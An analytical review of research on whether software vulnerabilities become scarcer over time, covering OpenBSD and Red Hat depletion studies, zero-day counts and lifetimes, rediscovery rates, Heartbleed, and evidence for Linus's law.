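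That conclusion is weaker than saying the rate was constant. Seven of the eight slopes are negative, and some are steep. People found fewer than five vulnerabilities a quarter in Red Hat 7.0 on average, so a fall of 0.63 a quarter would have brought discoveries close to zero within three years. The counts were too few and too scattered to distinguish such a fall from chance. The result for 2000 also became significant when Rescorla filled in some missing version numbers. He took this sensitivity as a sign of artefacts in the data, though a real but modest decline could look much the same.

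Rescorla also pooled all the vulnerabilities, despite the bias, to see how strong depletion could be. In the best case, the half-life was about 2.5 years, meaning that people would take that long to find half of the remaining vulnerabilities. One pooled curve implied a total of 1,521 vulnerabilities, with over 90% already found, so the bias may well have been large. The serious vulnerabilities ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

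### OpenBSD's old code

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They followed it from version 2.3, released in May 1998, through fourteen later versions until November 2005. Over those 7.5 years people reported 140 vulnerabilities. The researchers used the project's version control system, which stores every change to the code, to trace each one to the release in which it first appeared. When in doubt, they chose the earliest possible date.

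Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter call these *foundational*. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had stayed unchanged since 2.3, so the old code was not obviously worse than the new.

Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a split that omits one of the 87. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, and the Laplace test also showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably. According to this model, reports of foundational vulnerabilities came at a rate of one every 20 days at the start of the study and one every 42 days at the end.

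Ozment and Schechter also use the model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities. This is puzzling because the model's name suggests that it is the logarithmic Poisson curve described earlier, which rises without limit and so gives no total from which to calculate a percentage.

The decline was slow. Half of the reported foundational vulnerabilities survived more than 961 days, or 2.6 years, after the release of version 2.3. The true median is probably longer, because some flaws were older than that release and others were still undiscovered.

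### Why the two studies disagree

Ozment and Schechter attribute part of the disagreement to ICAT. People who report a flaw often check only recent versions of a program, so ICAT might list a mistake made in 1996 as affecting only a version from 2001. Tracing the code avoids this error. But as Rescorla himself pointed out, the error should have biased his results toward showing a decline. It moves a late discovery in the old version to the early discoveries in the new one, so both versions seem to improve faster than they do. The wrong dates could still have hidden a decline by adding noise.

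The length of the records probably explains more. Rescorla had about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. In the first three years of the OpenBSD study, the number of foundational vulnerabilities fixed rose from 22 in the first three releases to 29 in the next three. If Ozment and Schechter had stopped then, they would have found no decline either.

This does not explain why Rescorla saw no sign of improvement in Windows NT 4.0 over nearly seven years. The choice of system may matter. OpenBSD's developers had audited their code extensively and fixed many vulnerabilities before version 2.2, and they kept looking for more. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because, if even its flaws showed no decline, those of less careful projects presumably would not either. But they did find a decline, and the same reasoning does not extend that result to other projects. It shows that depletion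 is possible in a carefully maintained system, but it is weak evidence about Windows.

Either result is compatible with Premise 4, which requires only that depletion be slow. A customer who installed OpenBSD 2.3 and waited two and a half years would still have had most of the foundational flaws that people reported by 2005.

### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities, 114 of them found after the earlier study. That is about 20 a year up to late 2005 and 8 a year afterwards, including flaws in new code. They also collected 1,630 vulnerabilities found in Firefox between 2011 and 2020.

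Shi and colleagues report that the number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both products. Part of this fall comes from their method. They count a vulnerability only if somebody had found it by 2020, and the newest releases had been open to scrutiny for the least time. They acknowledge that the figures for recent releases may be too low. The fall in the number of vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD each year is better evidence, because it does not depend on knowing which flaws remain.

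The density of vulnerabilities in newly added OpenBSD code, however, rose and fell without a clear trend, and Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. OpenBSD as a whole could still become safer, because most of the code in each release came from the previous one, and some of its flaws had already been removed.

Shi and colleagues found that the median lifetime of a vulnerability, from the release that introduced it to the patch, was 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox. The OpenBSD figure is about half of Ozment and Schechter's 961 days, but the two studies used different methods, so the difference does not mean that people had become twice as fast at finding flaws. Ozment and Schechter counted only foundational vulnerabilities and chose the earliest possible date in doubtful cases. For their main estimate, Shi and colleagues used the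 date of the newest line that each patch changed.

The choice of line can change the date it gives a vulnerability by years. One OpenBSD patch deleted a 64-line function. Programmers had last changed 63 of the lines for version 6.2 and the other for version 4.5, which came out 17 releases, or more than eight years, earlier. The newest and oldest lines gave the same date for only 38% of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities and 44% of those in Firefox.

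### Products that keep changing

Most customers install new versions of their software over the years, and those versions contain new mistakes. Neuhaus and Plattner therefore counted all fixes for vulnerabilities, old and new, in Mozilla's products, the Apache web server and Tomcat, which runs web applications written in Java. If vulnerabilities were becoming scarcer and harder to fix, the rate of fixes should have fallen.

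Neuhaus and Plattner found no convincing decline in the rate of vulnerability fixes. Mozilla's rate dropped sharply, but probably because of the change of repository mentioned earlier. Apache's rate was arguably constant from 2007, and Tomcat's rose. The evidence from Tomcat is particularly thin. Neuhaus and Plattner could match only 21 of its 89 reported vulnerabilities to a fix, and none of the reports from 2007 or earlier, so some apparent increase was almost inevitable. They also counted most Tomcat vulnerabilities twice, because programmers usually fixed each one separately in two supported versions.

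This result is compatible with the decline in OpenBSD. The number of undiscovered foundational flaws can only fall, but programmers can add new flaws to a product still under development as they remove old ones. Little's law, used earlier for flaws awaiting repair, also applies to flaws awaiting discovery. If programmers add 50 vulnerabilities a year and each survives for four years on average, the product will contain about 200 at any time. People could find and fix 50 a year indefinitely without reducing that number.

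In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, measuring from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it. The average lifetime was about four years, but it varied by project from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. They used an automatic method, which they checked against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, another large study, found that half of the vulnerabilities it examined went unfixed for more than a year.

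Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. With an average lifetime of four years, people find about 22% of the remaining flaws each year, counting only flaws that are eventually found. Rescorla's pooled data gave almost the same average, 48.6 months. Both averages leave out flaws that nobody has found, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A growing project also has more young flaws than old ones, which shortens the average.

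The change in lifetimes over the years is more informative. If old code had few flaws left, most of the flaws fixed each year would be recent. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws fixed each year was rising, largely because the code as a whole was getting older. People were therefore still finding flaws in old code. But vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest, and in some projects the gap widened over time. The researchers tentatively interpreted this widening as a sign of maturity.

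They prefer lifetimes to counts because lifetimes depend less on how hard people search. Twice as many searchers might find twice as many flaws in a year without changing the average age of those flaws much. But lifetimes still depend on where people search. If searchers turned from new features to old code, the average age of the flaws they found would rise even if the number of flaws in the new and old code had not changed.

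### Fewer flaws or fewer searchers

None of these studies could control for search effort, which public databases do not record. Rescorla's only indicator of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain.

Geer shows what is missing by borrowing a method that biologists use to count frogs. Suppose a biologist catches 78 frogs in a pond and takes them away, then catches 57 in a second hunt of the same length. The method assumes that each hunt catches the same share of the frogs present. The second catch is 27% smaller, so the first hunt removed about 27% of the frogs, and the pond started with about 290. Geer suggests treating patches as the catch, and says the OpenBSD study should probably be read this way.

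The method estimates a total of 112 foundational flaws from the 58 found in the first half of that study and the 28 found in the second, which leaves 26 still to be found. But if people searched less in the second half, and so found only half as large a share of the remaining flaws, they would have found 56 at full effort, only 3% fewer than in the first half. The estimated total would then be about 1,700, with nearly 1,600 left. The same reports could therefore come from a system that had lost three-quarters of its foundational flaws or only a twentieth.

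A constant rate of discovery is just as ambiguous, because growing effort can hide depletion. If a product has 100 flaws and searchers find 20% of the remaining flaws in the first year, then 25%, 33%, 50% and finally all of them, they find 20 flaws every year for five years. Windows NT 4.0 could have been running out of flaws throughout Rescorla's study if enough new people started searching it each year.

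Biologists have another method, capture-recapture, that does not require equal effort. They mark some frogs, release them and later check how many in a second catch are marked. If they mark 41 frogs and 6 of the next 62 they catch have marks, about a tenth of the population is marked, so there are around 400 frogs. For software, Geer proposes hiring three or more teams to test the same product independently. The more their findings overlap, the fewer flaws remain to be found. He knew of nobody who had tried this on undiscovered zero-days.

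The method works well only if all flaws are about equally easy to find. Two teams that found the same 20 obvious mistakes would conclude there were only 20, even if the product also contained a thousand subtle ones. Geer cites a 1993 study of software design reviews that suggested grouping flaws by difficulty and estimating each group separately. That requires both teams to find some of the same flaws in every group, which is least likely for the hardest flaws.

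## Zero-days and how long they stay secret

Attackers are in effect another team testing the same product, like the teams Geer wanted to hire, but they don't share their results. Public counts include a flaw that an attacker finds only after somebody else finds it too or catches the attacker using it. Zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available, are the main evidence of what attackers find on their own.

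### Google's yearly counts

Google's threat intelligence group tracks zero-days in all vendors' products and counted 90 for 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The yearly total has been between about 60 and 100 since 2021 and was lower before that.

| Zero-days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Operating systems | 33 | 31 | 39 |
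| Mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Enterprise products | – | 36 | 43 |
| Used by groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Used by criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Enterprise products, such as firewalls and business software, accounted for 48% of zero-days exploited in 2025, their highest share so far. About half of these flaws were in security and networking products. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of all zero-days. Microsoft's products had 25, Google's 11 and Apple's 8, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*.

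Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days to a type of attacker. It linked 18 to commercial surveillance vendors (companies that sell spyware), 15 to state espionage groups and nine to criminals seeking money. The first two figures each include three likely attributions. Spyware vendors had never accounted for the largest share before, but Clement Lecigne, a security engineer at Google, said in The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) that most of the vendors Google tracks sell primarily to nation-states.

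All these figures are minimums, because Google can count only the zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. They can also rise when detection or security improves. Mobile zero-days increased in 2025 partly because researchers recovered more complete exploit chains, in which an attacker uses several flaws in turn to reach one goal. In earlier years, researchers had sometimes found only one flaw from a chain. Some attackers also needed longer chains because phones had become harder to break into.

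The fall in browser zero-days is also ambiguous, because Charrier and colleagues think both that browsers have become more secure and that attackers have become better at hiding. They suspect that their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a company's network, such as routers, is too low, since most of these devices lack intrusion-detection software.

### Looking for attacks that everyone missed

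Older counts of zero-days varied widely. For 2009, the security company Symantec identified 12, while analysts at another company, Qualys, reported knowing of 56. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) tried to find attacks that nobody had noticed at the time.

"Before We Knew It", a study by researchers at Symantec, used the company's records of programs downloaded on 11 million computers. The researchers started with vulnerabilities that had since become public, listed the malicious files known to exploit each one, and looked up when those files first appeared on users' machines. If a file appeared before the vulnerability was disclosed, somebody had used the file in a zero-day attack.

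This method found 18 zero-days from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that were previously unknown to the field. Symantec's analysts had counted 43 over the same four years, so the 11 additions from one new data source raised their total by about a quarter.

The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a range of 19 days to 30 months. These durations are probably underestimates, because an attack could have begun earlier on machines outside the sample, and the study had only about four years of data. The study also left out any flaw still secret when Bilge and Dumitras did their work, and such flaws may well last the longest.

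Most of the attacks reached few computers until the flaw became public. The number of attacks then grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. If every attack did the same damage, the cost of break-ins before disclosure (Rescorla's C_priv) would be tiny compared with the cost afterwards (C_pub). But the early attackers usually chose their targets, and one theft from a company may do more damage than thousands of infections on home computers. The method may also overstate the growth, because it missed early attacks if Symantec never recognised the files as malicious.

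### A private collection of exploits

An attacker may know about a flaw long before using it. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied this earlier period in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Their data came from a private group that searches for vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them, and covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold. They use "zero-day" for any vulnerability without a public patch, even if nobody has used it in an attack.

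By March 2016, other people had disclosed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits, and the group itself had disclosed eight more. As far as anyone knew, 79 were still secret, including 13 in products their vendors no longer maintained. Programmers had removed the flaws behind another 21 from new versions while rewriting the code, apparently without realising that they were security problems. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

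Averaging only the exploits that had become public would have underestimated how long exploits stay secret. Ablon and Bogart therefore applied survival analysis, a method common in medicine, to 127 exploits with suitable records, including those still secret when the study ended. Half became public within 5.07 years of the group's discovery. A quarter did so within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years.

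To calculate an average, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the survival curve beyond the data. They assumed that a secret flaw has the same chance of exposure every year, however old it is. This gave an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. They sometimes mistakenly describe that interval as the range in which any given exploit's life will fall. It shows the uncertainty in the average, and by their own estimate half of the exploits lasted less than 5.07 years.

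Ablon and Bogart's average is far longer than Bilge and Dumitras's 312 days, partly because the two studies measure different periods. Bilge and Dumitras start at the first recorded attack, while Ablon and Bogart start when the group found the flaw and allow for flaws that are still secret. Actual use may also expose a flaw sooner, though none of the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's use had exposed a flaw they had found.

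The RAND figure is also longer than the four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found between an average flaw's introduction and its repair. Their average leaves out flaws that nobody has found. Professional exploit writers may also concentrate on flaws deep in the code that others are slow to find.

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a practitioner named Brown, who put the average life of a zero-day exploit closer to one year, with a minimum of a month and a maximum of three years. The RAND data give his estimate some support. The group had bought nine exploits from outsiders, and the seven that had become public lasted less than a year and a half on average. That sample is very small, however, and other groups may hold flaws that are easier to find.

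If the RAND estimates are roughly right, an attacker doesn't need a large stock of exploits. If somebody has three for the same product, each with an independent 50% chance of staying secret for five years, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. Independence is doubtful, however, because researchers tend to search the part of a program where somebody has just found a flaw. An attacker can also use an exploit for most of the time the flaw stays secret, since the group took a median of only 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit.

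### How often two parties find the same flaw

Governments that keep vulnerabilities for spying want to know how likely others are to find them. Ablon and Bogart's best-known estimate is that 5.76% of a stock of secret vulnerabilities becomes public within a year. Over 90 days, the figure is 0.87%.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the exploit lifetimes in the same study. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk is constant, about 14% should become public in the first year. If a quarter become public within 1.51 years, the yearly rate is about 17%. The study got 5.76% by dividing its record into one-year intervals, calculating the share of the stock that became public in each, and taking the median. A median gives little weight to the worst years. When Ablon and Bogart used 30-day intervals, the median was zero, although dozens of exploits had become public over the whole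 period. The stock also included exploits that the lifetime estimates left out because their status was unknown or their flaws had disappeared in rewritten code. The yearly risk that a newly discovered flaw will become public is probably well above 5.76%.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied the question from the vendors' side. They collected vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, reported in four open-source products and counted how many a second party had also reported.

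| Product | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported by a second party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most of these second reports came quickly. Within three months of the first report, somebody else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of the Android ones. Both rates are more than ten times RAND's figure for 90 days.

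Much of the gap comes from differences between the samples. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people chose to report, in popular products whose vendors often pay for reports. Many of those people use the same tools, such as fuzzers, and so find the same flaws. The RAND collection came from a single group that wanted flaws it could exploit, and about 60% of the flaws in it were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. The group's researchers may have relied more on reading code by hand, which tends to find different flaws than fuzzing does.

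The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a match when any two parties, one of which could be the vendor, found the same flaw. The RAND study counted a match only when somebody made public a flaw that this one group already held.

Herr and colleagues' rediscovery rates are probably too low for the products they studied. Once a patch is out, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the patch, which can be as short as a week for an open-source project. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. But some finders watch where well-known researchers are working and look in the same places, so not every match is an independent discovery.

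The first version of the paper had higher rates because it counted some cases where one person reported a flaw twice or Google's automated fuzzing system found the same flaw again. Removing these duplicates lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The first version also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected each year. Herr and colleagues dropped this calculation from the revision, noting that nobody outside government knows how the government's flaws differ from others.

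Even a few percentage points in the rediscovery rate matter when there are many flaws. Android had 287 recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in 2016. A second party would find 17 of them at a rediscovery rate of 6% and 63 at a rate of 21.9%.

Neither study measures how often two attackers secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this overlap is what most worries critics of government secrecy. Rival agencies might look for similar flaws in similar ways, and so find the same ones more often than the RAND figures suggest. But they might also stop searching a product once they have a few ways in, which would make overlap rarer.

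Ablon and Bogart note that two searchers will rarely find the same flaw if a product has a great many flaws, or if it has only a few that are very hard to find. Low overlap between searchers' finds therefore doesn't show whether the supply of flaws will run out.

### Patches that leave related flaws open

Attackers can sometimes recover quickly from a patch because it fixes one flaw but leaves similar ones nearby. In 2015 the security company Zimperium disclosed a group of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. An attacker could take over a phone by sending it a specially made message, even if the owner never opened it. According to Herr and colleagues, the patch for the original flaw left many related ones open, and several parties later found some of them independently.

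A fix may also fail to reach every copy of the faulty code. Ablon and Bogart describe a flaw in a Microsoft product whose code was also used in another company's product. Microsoft patched its version, but the flaw remained secret and usable in the other company's. Another flaw was harmless in the 32-bit version of a system but became exploitable in the 64-bit version, where it remained for more than five years before it was patched.

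Vendors and their customers can misjudge a flaw even when they know about it. One public database listed a flaw only as a way to crash a program, but the private group had found that attackers could use it to gain greater control of the machine. A customer who relied on the database entry might reasonably have put off installing the patch.

Patching can still delay an attacker. If an exploit depends on a chain of three flaws, fixing any one of them stops it from working. The attacker then has to find a replacement, which may be easy or take months. The other two flaws remain in the product and can be used in a new chain.

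### Zero-days as evidence about testing

Zero-days are strong evidence that testing before release misses exploitable flaws. Microsoft, Google and Apple have large security teams, yet attackers used at least 44 zero-days against their products in 2025.

Zero-days are much weaker evidence about how well any particular vendor tests. Attackers choose products that their targets use, so Microsoft's 25 zero-days may reflect the popularity of Windows more than the quality of its code. Charrier and colleagues also found that many flaws in security and networking products came from basic mistakes, such as failing to check input or user permissions. They believe proper development standards could prevent these mistakes, so such cases don't show that testing has reached its limits.

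Attackers also seem to use only a small share of vulnerabilities as zero-days. Google's figures for Android imply about 150 vulnerabilities in 2024, but the company's threat researchers counted nine zero-days that year across all mobile devices. Even if all nine were in Android, they would be about 6% of its vulnerabilities. The true share could be higher, since some attacks go undetected. But many vulnerabilities are of little use to an attacker, such as a buffer overflow that no outside input can reach.

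Most attackers do not need a zero-day, because many people are slow to install patches. Bilge and Dumitras found that 42% of the vulnerabilities used in attacks on ordinary computers had exploits in circulation within 30 days of disclosure. Old flaws remain useful to attackers for years. Nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

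## Whether many eyes make bugs shallow

Attackers find some flaws before people who would report them do. One proposed remedy is to publish a program's source code so that anyone can look for flaws and suggest repairs. Eric Raymond made the best-known case for this open-source approach in his 1999 book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. Given enough co-developers and beta-testers (people who try a program before its final release), he wrote, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

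Raymond first wrote that every problem would be "transparent to somebody". His chapter *Release Early, Release Often* recounts Torvalds's objection that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it. Torvalds thought finding it was the bigger challenge.

The law combines three claims: many people look at the code, they find its flaws, and someone then sees how to fix them. If all three held for security flaws, popular open-source programs would soon have none left, which contradicts premise 4.

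### Users and searchers

Raymond's "eyeballs" include both people who stumble on faults while using a program and people who search for them. Users are good at exposing faults that ordinary use triggers, even if it does so very rarely. If each of a million users would encounter a fault on average once in 5,000 years, some user will encounter it about every other day.

*Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) treats vulnerabilities as conceptually different from other bugs. As Ozment pointed out, many appear only when an adversary deliberately supplies abnormal data. Having more users would therefore not expose these vulnerabilities unless some of those users went looking for them.

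Publishing source code doesn't guarantee that anyone will search it for vulnerabilities. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, Schneier repeats his 1999 warning that security researchers are busy and fickle. He said then that he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. He thought Linux was different, because many very good engineers had examined its security code. He also cites later data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, showing that vulnerabilities in its libraries go undetected for four years on average.

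### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for many websites. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of a serious flaw in it, called Heartbleed. Two computers can check that their encrypted connection is still open by sending each other short messages to repeat back. An attacker could send OpenSSL such a message and greatly overstate its length. OpenSSL would then return the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords or the private keys that protect a site's traffic.

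The flaw left about 18% of websites using encrypted connections vulnerable, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. Datamation noted that it had been in the published code for over two years before two teams independently found it. Ordinary users had no reason to notice it, since their connections worked normally.

Very few people maintained OpenSSL before Heartbleed. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, describes the project in that period as almost moribund. It had two main developers, neither full-time, and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. The code was hard to read, which discouraged newcomers. Only 51 people are recorded as having contributed changes in the project's first 16 years, and the project later listed a lack of code review among its problems.

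Automated checks had lapsed too. OpenSSL's programmers stopped mentioning the static analysis service Coverity in their records after January 2009 and did not mention it again until May 2014, a month after Heartbleed was disclosed. That gap covers the whole period in which the flaw went unnoticed. Regular scans might still have missed it, because such tools had difficulty with mistakes of this kind.

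Some commentators were still praising open source as inherently more secure because so many people work on it. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), written two days after the disclosure, called for that notion to "be squashed". For OpenSSL, at least, hardly anyone was reading the code, even though an enormous number of people used the library.

### What people found once they looked

Heartbleed brought OpenSSL money and attention. The Linux Foundation set up an initiative that paid for two full-time developers and an audit of the code, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown to fifteen. It began to require a review of every change, wrote many more tests and took up fuzzing. The number of known vulnerabilities rose sharply:

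| | Up to 2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Average per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 had already been there for anyone to find, and some were probably very old. Version 0.9.8, released in 2005, has 103 known vulnerabilities, but people had reported only 64 across all versions by the end of 2013. So they must have found at least 39 of the 103 after that, when the version was more than eight years old.

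The table exaggerates the jump somewhat, because the first average covers 16 years but OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities begins only in 2002. In the four years before Heartbleed, people reported 7.0 vulnerabilities a year, so the increase was about fourfold. A sudden growth in users can hardly explain an increase that large, since OpenSSL was already widely used. The obvious explanation is that more people were looking for vulnerabilities, and looking harder.

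It is less clear whose searching mattered. After Heartbleed, 554 people contributed changes, but 331 of them contributed only one. Some of the growth in contributors may reflect better record-keeping, because the project moved its work to GitHub at about the same time. Only 16 vulnerability reports name the technique that exposed the flaw, and all 16 name fuzzing, so some of the new searching was automated. The auditors reported several possible vulnerabilities in 2016, but only one entry on OpenSSL's list credits them.

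The decline after 2016 looks like modest evidence of depletion. Fuzzing and static analysis continued, and the vulnerabilities people still found were less severe. But public interest had presumably faded by then, and the project had removed about a tenth of its code in early 2015, including support for obsolete systems. Deleting code can remove flaws that nobody has found. Walden concludes that a low vulnerability count is a poor indicator of security, because it may only mean that a project makes little effort to find vulnerabilities.

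### Files that many people work on

Heartbleed is a single case. To look for a general pattern, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams compared files within the same program. If extra developers help, files that many people have worked on should have fewer vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the version of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security* (Meneely and Williams, 2010) added PHP, a programming language for websites, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic.

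For each file, they counted the developers who had changed it in the 16 to 24 months before a release. They then checked whether programmers later had to patch it for a vulnerability. The fullest account comes from Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*:

| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
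| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Developers per vulnerable file | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Developers per other file | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Changes per vulnerable file | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Changes per other file | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

In all three programs, vulnerable files had more developers than other files, the opposite of what a simple reading of Raymond would predict. Of the Linux files that nine or more people had changed, 44% had a known vulnerability, compared with about 3% of all the files studied. But there were few such files, and they made up less than a tenth of the vulnerable ones.

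Meneely suggests that having too many developers can make a file more vulnerable, but the table points to a simpler explanation. Vulnerable files also had far more changes, and each change is a chance to make a mistake. A file that changes often will have more developers and more mistakes, even if the number of developers does no harm. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of many developers from the effect of many changes.

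It also counts people who changed a file, while Linus's law is at least as much about people who read or test it. A file with no known vulnerability may also be one that nobody has searched. If outsiders concentrated on the busiest files after release, they would have found more of the flaws there, and Linus's law would explain part of the result.

Another of Meneely's measures partly supports Raymond. He linked developers in a network if they had changed the same file within a month of each other, then looked for files that connected otherwise separate groups. These files were also more likely to be vulnerable. Meneely interprets this as a sign that the groups were not sharing what they knew, so the files did not fully benefit from their different perspectives.

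A 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, came closer to counting the people who read the code because it covered code review, in which developers read each other's changes before accepting them. The researchers analysed 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review security fixes.

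The finding about the number of reviewers is hard to interpret. Patients who have seen five specialists are usually sicker than those who have seen one, and developers may likewise call in more reviewers for code that worries them. Reviewers may also relax when they know that others are checking the same change. The finding about reviewers' experience is easier to accept, because if developers sent the riskiest code to the most experienced reviewers, the benefit of experience would look smaller than it is.

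### What a reviewer sees

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same code. In one, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and none of the 30 found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

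This is only limited evidence against Raymond, who never claimed that one person would find everything. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw. The chance that ten reviewers all miss it is about 11%, and with 30 it is about 0.1%. If each has only a 1% chance, 30 reviewers will still miss the flaw 74% of the time, and it takes 459 to reduce that to 1%. So "enough eyeballs" might mean ten people for one flaw and hundreds for another.

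The calculation also assumes that each reviewer's chance of finding a bug is independent of the others'. If reviewers all learned from the same textbooks, or all trust the same part of the program, they will tend to miss the same things. If nobody knows that a certain type of mistake is dangerous, adding reviewers won't help catch it.

What reviewers find also depends on what they are looking for. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a vulnerability found it after the researchers warned them about it, though 60 participants still could not. Most reviewers get no such warning. In one set of Chromium reviews, only about 1% of the comments dealt with security. A developer who is checking whether a change works may read vulnerable code without noticing the problem.

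### New searchers and old ones

The evidence most favourable to Raymond comes from bug bounties, because everyone who takes part is looking for bugs. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

Across these programmes, the number of bugs found grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers taking part, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. But individual researchers soon struggled to find more. By Maillart and colleagues' fit, a tenth discovery in the same programme was only about a seventieth as common as a first. Total rewards grew with each discovery, but too slowly to make up for the falling chance of finding another bug. Researchers did much better when they moved between programmes.

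Maillart and colleagues see this as support for Brady and colleagues' explanation of why a second tester finds new flaws so quickly. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. Uber used its bounty partly to identify a small group of experts to hire, and they criticise the company for treating researchers as substitutes for one another.

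The advice is plausible, but the data don't establish it. They consist of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing probably don't appear in them. If every researcher counted has found at least one bug, more researchers must mean more bugs. Well-known companies with large, flawed products may also attract more researchers, in which case the flaws would explain the number of researchers. Nobody recorded how many hours researchers spent searching. Some may have stopped because they had run out of ideas, and others because they had found an easier target.

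There is good evidence that easier targets drew people away. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes each received about 1.2 fewer reports. This complicates another of Maillart and colleagues' findings, that discoveries decline after a programme's launch as 1/t^0.4. A programme receives about 40% as many reports per week when it is ten times as old. Under the K/t law, it would receive 10% if search effort stayed constant. The bounty record therefore shows no sign of early depletion, even though some searchers were leaving. New participants may have replaced them, or the companies may have kept adding new code.

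Individual programmes also varied. Twitter's programme received reports at an almost constant rate, while reports to the one run by VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after the programme launched.

### Whether the fix is obvious

Raymond's claim about fixes holds up best of the three. Most of the vulnerabilities Meneely studied in Linux, PHP and Wireshark were small mistakes that programmers fixed by changing no more than a few lines. Heartbleed was similar. Once somebody pointed out that OpenSSL used a message's stated length without checking it, any competent programmer could see that the code needed a check.

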